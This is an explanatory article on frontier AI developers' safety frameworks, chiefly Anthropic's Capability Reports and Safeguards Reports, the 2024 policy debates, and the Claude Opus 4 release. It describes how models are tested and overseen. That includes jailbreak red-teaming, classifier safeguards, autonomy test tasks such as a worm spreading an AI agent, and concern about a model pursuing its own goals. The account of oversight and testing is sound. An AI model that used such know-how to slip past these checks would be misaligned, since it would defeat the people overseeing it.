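# Capability reports and safeguards reports in AI developers' safety frameworks

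## What a written determination is and why companies began to require one

Capability reports and safeguards reports are internal documents in which developers of the most advanced AI models assess whether a new model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced them in October 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, adopted its own versions in 2025, and Google DeepMind reviews a similar document that it calls a safety case. Senior people at the company read the document and then make a formal decision, called the determination, on which the model's release may depend.

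A developer sets the rules for written determinations in its safety framework, a published policy on when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections and who decides. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

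Most frameworks set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and they are usually described in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), for example, sets one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards are measures that make the harm less likely. Some apply to the product, such as training the model to refuse or screening its answers with software. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the company's controls.

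### From a test result to a release

Suppose a developer has set a threshold of this kind for biological weapons and has just trained a new model. Testers ask it several hundred questions about laboratory work, and it answers as well as specialists do. This doesn't show that the model can guide a beginner through weeks of bench work, so the developer also runs a trial. One group of novices plans the work with the model's help, a second group has only a search engine, and the first group does somewhat better.

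The staff who write the Capability Report must now argue what these two results mean. They cannot make a convincing case that the model is below the threshold, so the executives decide to treat it as if it had crossed it. Engineers add a filter that blocks answers about dangerous pathogens, and hired attackers spend weeks trying to get past it, which is called red-teaming. In a Safeguards Report, the staff argue that the filter holds up. The executives accept the argument, and the company starts selling the model with the filter running. On the day of release, the company publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks.

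A dangerous model can look harmless if testers use clumsy prompts or test a version that refuses to answer. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, and readers of a Capability Report have to judge whether the testers did enough of it.

### What the first policies fixed in advance

The first policies had no such reports. Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of the RSP on 19 September 2023 and built it around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 was the baseline for models at the time, and ASL-3 was the next, stricter level. Anthropic wrote down the test for one kind of danger, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help.

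The test had five tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They included setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys, and writing a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 for each try. If it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three or more, Anthropic had to pause training unless it already had the ASL-3 measures for guarding the weights in place.

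Anthropic also tried to build in a margin. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the danger level, so that a model could not cross that level between tests.

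The policy left room for revision. Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change, and it had not settled on tests for biological weapons, the area where it expected risks to appear first. If a model triggered a warning on a test, the company could conclude that the test had been too cautious and write a new one. But it could not resume training until it had amended the public policy, which required approval from its board of directors.

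Three months later, OpenAI (2023) took a different approach in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework centered on a Scorecard that graded a model as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The model was graded in each area before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades after safeguards were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower. OpenAI described the grades in words, called its thresholds speculative, and left the choice of tests to the people who kept the Scorecard.

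OpenAI already required written reports. Its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, had to send a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of staff from across the company. The SAG weighed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive had named, made the decision, with or without the SAG's participation, and the board could reverse it. The monthly report tracked risks over time, but OpenAI did not tie it to the release of any particular model, and nobody had to argue in it that a model, with its safeguards, was fit for release.

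### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its pre-set tests with a requirement for staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would decide whether the case was good enough.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. Tests written in advance can miss new risks, and they can also trigger well before the real threshold. The company's most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand had become impractical. It expected that collecting all the evidence in one document would give decision-makers a more complete picture and make it easier to get criticism from others.

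The company's own first year lends these reasons uneven support. On the page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from that year, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It swapped the placeholder autonomy tasks for others without amending the policy, which was ambiguous on whether it had to.
- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
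- In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody had a method that could predict such a margin with confidence.

A three-day delay is not an argument against fixed tests. The other items matter more, especially the last, because it means Anthropic had promised a measurement it did not know how to make. The missing elicitation is a shortfall in the work, and a written argument does not fix it, though it gives staff a place to admit it.

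*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) credits part of the company's new method to safety cases, which other high-risk industries had used for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why people can use a system safely enough in one particular setting. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that developers who only followed design rules had no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Whoever writes a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to persuade the reader otherwise.

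Anthropic adopted that starting point in its 2024 policy. Under the 2023 policy, a model stayed at ASL-2 until it showed warning signs. Under the 2024 policy, if staff could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. On paper the 2024 rule is stricter, because a lack of evidence now counts against release. But the reports fall short of full safety cases as Buhl and colleagues describe them, which also require a developer to justify the threshold itself and explain why every model below it is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues also record an old complaint that safety cases create false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

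The revision loosened the rules for safeguards in the same way. In 2023 Anthropic expected experts to spend at least many dozens of hours attacking an ASL-3 model on each dangerous topic. In 2024 it instead asked for a demonstration that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and it deliberately set no required number of hours or pass mark.

In the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter objected that the trigger for stronger safeguards now depended on the personal judgement of two executives, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. The commenter added that a chief executive has every incentive to release, since holding back might endanger the company. Another reader replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests either, and that the executives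 only accepted or rejected a case that staff had already made. The first commenter conceded both points but maintained that "at least 50% of the tasks" was an objective trigger, unlike an internal process that outsiders cannot see.

That narrower point is right. Anyone with the results could have checked whether the count had reached three. But Anthropic removed the number from a public document, so it no longer had to go to the board and amend that document before changing the test. This mattered less in practice, because Anthropic had already changed the tasks once without an amendment. The revision that removed the number also demoted the autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint", which called for more investigation but no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards by itself.

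Later experience suggests that fixed tests would have run into trouble anyway. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were already available by the time they ended. A fixed pass mark would have given an answer, but possibly a wrong one. A written argument relies on judgement instead, and in February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out a different threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the latest version of the policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still favours arguments over fixed lists and grants that one developer's idea of a good risk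 assessment may differ greatly from another's.

### The internal report, its summary and the system card

Press coverage and even careful commentary often confuse three documents. One of them, the Capability Report, is internal. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, it went to the two executives who decided whether to release the model. If they chose to release it, the report then went to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects part of the board. Some staff could read a lightly redacted version, and the rest got a summary.

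Anthropic also promised to publish summaries of the reports, without sensitive details, when it released a model. Readers of a summary see the conclusion and some of the evidence but cannot check what the company left out. For example, Anthropic says its internal Capability Report disclosed the missing elicitation techniques, but the public learned of them from the company's account of its first year.

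The system card, called a "model card" in the older policies, has a wider purpose than a Capability Report. It describes a model's abilities, limits and intended uses as well as its tests, and developers published such cards before anyone wrote a Capability Report. The two are confused because a card may contain a summary of a Capability Report. The company publishes the card with the release, after the decision, for customers, researchers and journalists. The card therefore shows what the company chose to say about a determination, and is weaker evidence of what information the executives had when they made it.

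### What can follow a report

The point of all this paperwork is to affect what the company does. The possible effects on a release, from strongest to weakest, are these:

1. Refused release. The company keeps the model from outside users altogether, or withdraws one already on sale. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for withdrawal, and even for deleting a model's weights, but the company expected such steps to be rare.
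2. Delay. The model comes out later than planned, while staff finish tests or safeguards.
3. Narrower access. Only selected customers get the model. Anthropic in 2023 imagined vetted cancer researchers using biological abilities too dangerous for everyone else, and OpenAI counted a restriction to trusted parties as a safeguard that could bring a model's grade down.
4. Release with added safeguards. The general public gets the model, with filters, monitoring or security that earlier models lacked.
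5. No visible change. The company releases the model as it would have released any other.

One model can show several of these effects, such as a delay followed by a release with new filters. The strongest effect may also be the hardest to see, because outsiders may never hear of a model that a developer decided not to release because of a report. Anthropic noted in 2024 that if it did not release a model publicly, it would probably share the test details with the US government instead of publishing them.

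When a restriction follows a report, the report may not be the cause. A company that offers a new model to only a few dozen customers may lack the computing power to serve more, may have planned a gradual launch for commercial reasons, or may be responding to a government request. Executives can also decide first and have staff write up the reasons afterwards. It is just as easy to overlook a framework's effect when nothing changes after a report. Engineers who expect a model to cross a threshold may have built the filter it requires months earlier. Anthropic says its policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, and cites the filters, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, that it developed to comply with the ASL-3 standard.

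The best evidence that a report caused a company to act would be a release plan that was recorded before the report and changed after it, or testimony from a person with access and no stake in the company. More often, the only evidence is the company's own explanation. That explanation has some value, particularly when the action cost the company money, but a developer benefits from looking careful and chooses which internal debates to describe.

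## Anthropic's Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports as the 2024 policy set them out

The rules for the two reports were in force from October 2024 until February 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy and moved to company-wide Risk Reports. Anthropic revised the rules twice in between, splitting and adding some thresholds in March 2025 and narrowing one security requirement in May 2025, but the steps stayed the same.

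### When full testing was due

Anthropic staff made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. If it wasn't, they could skip the full tests. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could also order full tests at any time.

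A model's effective compute is the computing power it would have taken to reach the same test scores with older training methods. When engineers train a series of models in the same way with increasing computing power, scores on a given test usually rise along a fairly regular curve. If a new model, trained with better methods and only twice the computing power of an old one, scores as well as the curve predicts for four times the power, its effective compute is four times that of the old model. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining, the long first stage of training, on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It called the measure an open research question and said it might switch to another.

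The six-month rule covered improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), better prompts, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Anthropic had no way to measure how much these improvements add, so it used elapsed time instead. The 2023 policy had set the interval at three months. Anthropic said it doubled the interval because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

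A model can improve a lot without reaching the fourfold mark, which the 2023 policy also used. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of fixing and extending real software, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. Anthropic still put the new model below the mark. It chose to test the model for dangerous abilities anyway, and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could have released a model with a similar jump in ability without a Capability Report, as long as the last full tests were recent enough.

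### The argument in a Capability Report

When a model needed full testing, staff had to argue that it was far enough from each capability threshold. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic compared what people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed these people had money and up to a year, but no specialist training. The company also kept a private list of the specific weapons-related abilities it was worried about.

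The other threshold concerned AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training had added a factor of roughly 3, which together give about 35-fold growth in effective compute per year. A model would meet the speed-up condition if it caused two years of such progress in one, or roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35).

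Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critique by a writer who compares AI companies' safety commitments, points out two problems with this arithmetic. If computing power keeps growing at its usual pace, all the extra progress has to come from better methods, which would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as usual. And a company that waits until it has observed a 1,000-fold increase in one year will be progressing even faster by then. Anthropic's wording partly addresses the second problem, because it counted projected increases as well as observed ones.

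Staff could usually avoid this calculation, because Anthropic let them rule out the AI research threshold by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, but it promised to consult experts, run specialised tests before or after release, and record any important results alongside the Capability Report.

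For every threshold, the argument had four parts. Staff had to begin with threat models, which describe how a disaster could happen. Each one sets out who the attackers are, what route they take, which step they cannot manage without the model, and what harm follows. Staff had to list the most likely and most damaging routes and make a convincing case that they had not left out any route that carried a substantial share of the risk.

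The evaluations, or tests, came next and had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff had to explain why the model scored as it did and check that a low score didn't come from a badly designed test. They also had to take account of outside test results "when available". Stein-Perlman considered this wording a missed opportunity to promise more.

The rules on elicitation were more concrete. Anthropic told staff to assume that someone would steal the model or find a jailbreak, a way of getting past its refusals. They therefore had to test a version without the safety training that might hide what the model could do, and to consider the fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. In 2024 Anthropic also replaced the 2023 policy's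 fixed effort of 1% of compute with a requirement to match the effort testers expected from attackers, which is more relevant to the risk but harder to check.

For the fourth part, staff had to forecast how far public elicitation techniques would improve before the next round of full tests, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. This forecast replaced the sixfold safety margin in the 2023 policy. Anthropic described these estimates as informal and hoped to later make them reliable enough for risk judgements.

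The Capability Report's conclusions had to remain valid for some time after the tests ended. Staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even if someone stole it or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, barring surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and make the decision within about a month of the event that triggered them.

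Anthropic defined a Capability Report as a document "attesting that a model is sufficiently far" from the thresholds, so the definition assumes the report's conclusion. Executives could reject the argument, but nobody was required to write a document arguing that the model was dangerous, so any opposing case had to come from the draft's reviewers.

### The argument in a Safeguards Report

If the executives could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, staff had to write a separate Safeguards Report on each set of protections the threshold required. The weapons threshold required both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of the product, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers theft of the weights. For a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic required the security standard but not the deployment standard, along with a written case that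 the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

The report on deployment had to meet seven criteria:

- map the ways an attacker could use the product to cause a catastrophe
- build defences in layers, so that each can catch what the previous one missed
- show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently
- find and fix breaches before they added meaningfully to the danger
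- state in advance what evidence would show that risk was staying within the accepted range, and review it regularly
- set rules for giving trusted users a version with weaker safeguards, with other controls to make up the difference
- document how the model would meet the same criteria on a partner's systems

A company could satisfy these criteria in many ways. On the day the policy took effect, Anthropic published a non-binding sketch of its plan. It would vet customers who wanted looser safeguards. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to sort text, would check the user's request and Claude's answer while Claude was still writing it. In a slower system, a model that was cheap to run would skim conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. When someone found a new jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers on it. Stein-Perlman criticised much of the rest of the policy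 but liked this sketch, and argued that a company unwilling to commit to specific safeguards should at least share its plans.

The security report had four criteria:

- link the likely attackers and their methods to the assets they would go after
- follow established security standards on access, suppliers, monitoring and staffing, and extend them where necessary
- plan audits, including independent checks and attacks by well-known experts
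- document how the same protections would apply on a partner's systems

Anthropic also specified that the protections had to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state hackers who attack many targets. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make such groups much more dangerous. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or related work. Stein-Perlman noted that the company had put its share at around 8% in May 2024, which was already within that range.

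Anthropic had to review and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. While upgrading them, it also had to check that the model had not reached the next threshold, where ASL-3 would no longer be enough. In its March 2025 revision, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds at every upgrade, because it no longer thought that dangerous abilities came in neat levels.

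### Who wrote the reports and who decided

The policy did not specify who would write the reports, but Anthropic listed the teams involved when it announced the update. The Frontier Red Team handled threat models and capability tests, Trust & Safety built the protections against misuse, and Security and Compliance protected the weights. A group within the Alignment Science team ran what the company calls alignment stress-testing. An RSP team drafted the policy and coordinated the work across the company.

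Anthropic promised to ask internal teams that knew the work to criticize each report, and to seek outside experts' views while developing and carrying out the assessments. Comments on the finished report and the executives' conclusions were generally meant "to inform future refinements to our methodology", so they could arrive after the decision. For high-stakes issues, the executives would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding, but the policy did not require them to.

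The report then went to the chief executive and the RSO, who made the determination and settled any questions about the release. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had planned to convene a council if Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the company's preset warning scores. The RSO, the people leading the tests and outside experts would have judged whether the model was close enough to a threshold to need more tests or stronger protection. The October policy did not mention such a council.

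In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as RSO. He took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. The job involved much more than reading reports. The RSO also had to:

- propose changes to the policy
- oversee how the company carried it out and whether it had enough resources
- check major contracts against it
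- receive complaints from staff about violations, and tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk
- interpret the policy where it was unclear

One executive therefore helped write the rules, interpreted them, applied them and heard complaints about breaches. As some protection against this, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously and promised that complaints about the RSO's own conduct could go to members of the board. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, one reader argued that the RSO should serve a single three-year term that nobody could cut short. The reader also asked why the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) didn't make the determination, since both are more independent, and guessed that Anthropic thought the LTBT would know too little or act too slowly.

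If the executives decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". Anthropic gave neither body a vote at this step and set no waiting period in which they could read the report and object. The board still had its ordinary powers over the chief executive, and the LTBT elects part of the board. But unlike OpenAI's 2023 framework, Anthropic's policy didn't expressly let the board reverse a decision. The board did have to approve any change to the policy itself.

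### What happened if the argument failed

Whenever staff could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, the company had to add the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for a long time with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. A move to ASL-3 therefore did not prove that a model was dangerous, which became important with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

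If the safeguards fell short, Anthropic had to restrict both the model's release and further training. The chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers, switching users to a weaker model in one subject, or moving the weights to an isolated network. These had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the full standard while being quicker or simpler to put in place. Among adequate options, Anthropic would choose the one that disrupted customers least. The executives had to share their plan with the board and the LTBT, but the policy set no deadline for replacing the interim measures with the full safeguards. If the interim measures also failed, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model or delete its weights.

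The rule on training was stricter. If a new model in pretraining became as capable as one that already needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic had to pause training until it had put that security in place and established that the security was sufficient. Anthropic could continue training without safeguards against misuse, since customers could not yet use the new model.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. The 2023 policy had allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Stein-Perlman accepted the idea behind the footnote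 but wanted a blunter warning, such as an estimate of the deaths per year to expect from Anthropic's own risk-taking.

### What Anthropic published

Besides the summaries of its reports, Anthropic promised to publish its plans for future assessments, which it expected to update every six to twelve months. It also said it would periodically disclose possible violations of the policy. It would hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

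The announcement directed readers to a web page for the report summaries. In October 2024 the page linked to overviews for two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which Anthropic had released before the new policy existed. Later entries, up to May 2026, mostly log new versions of the policy and add no overviews of other models. One entry records a determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold. The page also lists no outside review of procedures, though Anthropic had promised only to commission one, not to publish it.

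System cards appear to have replaced the early overviews. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a section on how the company decided to release the models and determined their safety levels. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a section on the release decision, and reports the evaluations that the policy required. Anthropic (2026) condenses its system cards on a site called the Transparency Hub. Anthropic therefore kept publishing something at each release, and a full system card is much longer than the early overviews. But a reader looking for the summary of a particular report has to work out which parts of the card reflect it.

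Even the early accounts left out information an outsider would need to check them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic described the kinds of tests it ran and stated that the model stayed below "thresholds of concern" set in advance. It did not publish the thresholds or the model's scores on the weapons tests. It warned that its results might underestimate the capabilities of a version trained without safeguards, because safety training can make a model hedge its answers.

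### Criticism in 2024 and the replies

People argued over how Anthropic described the lapses it disclosed from its first year, including the tests that finished three days late. The main argument was about the missing elicitation techniques, which included step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best. Staff had recorded these gaps in an internal Capability Report, so at least one such report existed before the new policy required them. In public, Anthropic wrote that it believed "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low".

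Stein-Perlman did not believe that. He quoted Anthropic's own published evaluation of Claude 3 Opus, in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model and that better fine-tuning and prompting could improve its abilities considerably. He accepted that better elicitation would probably not have pushed the model over a threshold. A member of Anthropic's stress-testing team replied that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was far enough from the thresholds for the risk of crossing them to be low. Anthropic's public statement was still wrong as worded, and anyone who read only the updates page would have had a higher opinion of the tests than this staff member did.

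A second dispute was resolved in Anthropic's favour. Stein-Perlman had accused the company of presenting its 2023 autonomy threshold, success on half the tasks, as only a warning line. He withdrew the charge and apologised after staff and another commenter discussed the wording with him. The threshold had referred to a whole class of tasks, and the five that Anthropic listed were a sample from it. The commenter also pointed out that a model able to do exactly half of all such tasks would, if tested on five drawn at random, pass two or fewer half the time and so miss the required three. Counting one success in ten tries as a pass may have offset this. Either way, the fixed number was easy to check but rather noisy, and the noise is a better reason for dropping it than a missed deadline.

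The new testing interval also left a gap, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether full tests were due but didn't define the word. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if staff checked every two months, they might check after five and a half months, find that no test was due, and not check again until seven and a half months. The stress-testing team member read the text as already requiring full tests at least every six months, and Stein-Perlman invited Anthropic to say so directly. He doubted that the company would test too rarely, but the vague wording made it hard for him to tell others what it had committed to.

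Part of the dispute was about whether the policy had become weaker or just vaguer. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, said it had become both. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer. He thought the AI research threshold had risen and the deployment standard had weakened, but that the security standard had not. Another commenter thought the security rules had become clearer on the most important points, namely which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would check its defences. Stein-Perlman came to think that binding a company to particular safeguards years ahead would waste resources, since nobody knows which will work best. He concluded that a general commitment was better, but that a strong one would need outside auditors.

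That was his main objection to the procedure. Once a company replaces specific rules with arguments, a lot depends on who judges the arguments, and here the process wasn't "much more than CEO and RSO decide". He doubted that the policy could restrain a developer whose leaders did not take the risks seriously. One commenter, defending the policy, replied that no third party could currently carry out such an audit, and pointed to Anthropic's promise to seek expert feedback and fund new evaluators.

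A commenter speaking for METR, the nonprofit closest to that role, disagreed. The commenter wrote that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough tests for every company at short notice, but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, especially for lighter work such as reviewing a test plan or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. METR had an interest in getting more access, but it also knew better than Anthropic what METR could do. Anthropic could have offered that lighter oversight in 2024. In its policy, it promised the yearly outside check of its procedures, but on the substance of the reports it promised only to ask experts for their views.

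## Claude Opus 4: the first release under stronger safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. It put Opus 4, the more capable of the two, under ASL-3 safeguards and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. All its earlier models had been at ASL-2, so Opus 4 was the first release for which the policy required a Safeguards Report as well as a Capability Report. Anthropic has kept the Capability Report internal, but it published a long system card and a redacted version of one Safeguards Report, which makes this the best documented use of the two reports.

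### How Anthropic put the Capability Report together

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote the report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. Both documents went to the RSO, Jared Kaplan, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who made the determination. Anthropic also asked outside experts about the final results. Government AI safety institutes in the US and the UK tested Opus 4 before release and were due to receive a minimally redacted copy of the report. Anthropic did not publish the stress-testing team's criticism, so outsiders can't tell how critical the reviewers were or whether the report changed in response.

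A model's abilities change during training, and engineers save copies called snapshots at different points. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work. The Capability Report included the scores from every snapshot, so the executives could weigh abilities that the released version might lack. The system card mostly gives results for the released versions, so the public figures may be lower than the ones the executives saw.

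### The evidence on biological weapons

The weapons threshold covers biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, but Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological risks. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by the two government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave the company only high-level results.

The main experiment was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, and staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%,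 the Sonnet 4 group 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times) and the Opus 4 group 63% (2.53 times), though every plan had critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the threshold out. That was sensible for such a small trial, because each average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points, and an error in the control group's score affects every ratio. If the control group had averaged 12%, the bottom of its range, Opus 4's uplift would have been more than five times. Sonnet 4's would have been 3.5 times, also above the acceptable level.

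The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model was dangerous. Anthropic also considered written plans a weak substitute for a real attempt, which requires laboratory skill, materials and persistence as well.

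Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models, in both their standard and helpful-only versions. Anthropic asked them for a written judgement and set no pass mark. The testers found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

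Two long virology tasks required the models to work as agents, using tools to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic built the tasks with three specialist groups, Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. The scores below are from the best of five attempts. The table also shows scores on two question sets, one on weapons knowledge and one on virology problems that include images.

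| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | below 0.50 rules the threshold out, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | same as task 1 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge | match or beat experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Virology with images | experts' average score of 22.1% | above | above |

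The two question sets are of little use for comparing the models. Anthropic considered the knowledge test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already outscored the experts on the image questions.

### Why Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4

Staff could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. The model had passed the upper mark on one virology task, come close to the limit in the uplift trial and worried the Deloitte testers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested.

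Anthropic still did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, even though the model had passed the upper mark on one of the virology tasks, which Anthropic had defined as the point that would rule a model in. There are reasons not to base such a conclusion on one task, since Opus 4 still did poorly in other key parts of the process and nobody in the uplift trial produced a workable plan. But Anthropic had set the mark in advance, and it treated the result as a cause for more concern rather than as conclusive.

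Anthropic based its case for Sonnet 4 largely on the model's resemblance to Sonnet 3.7, which it had already cleared. When Deloitte regraded Sonnet 3.7 with the newer marking scheme, the model's uplift was 1.53 times, and Deloitte's testers found the two models similar. But Sonnet 4 scored between the lower and upper thresholds on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic wrote that the model remained below the upper threshold, but a model must score below the lower one to be ruled out. The uplift trial also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model. Anthropic planned further tests and did not expect them to change its decision.

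The trial, the expert judgements and the virology tasks all support Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 was more dangerous than Sonnet 4. They give weaker support to the claim that Sonnet 4 was safely below the threshold, which matters because Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the new classifiers.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. For weapons, it had to show that the model could not substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. One expert spent two days assessing this and found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 0.41 for the older model, but Anthropic had no clear pass mark for the test and treated the result as weak evidence. In four of six computational biology tasks, the models scored clearly below the threshold. For the AI research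 threshold, Anthropic surveyed its own researchers, who all agreed that Opus 4 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher.

### What Anthropic published about the safeguards

Anthropic published two documents on its safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is an overview of the measures against misuse and theft. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the internal argument that the measures against misuse were good enough. Anthropic did not publish the separate Safeguards Report on security.

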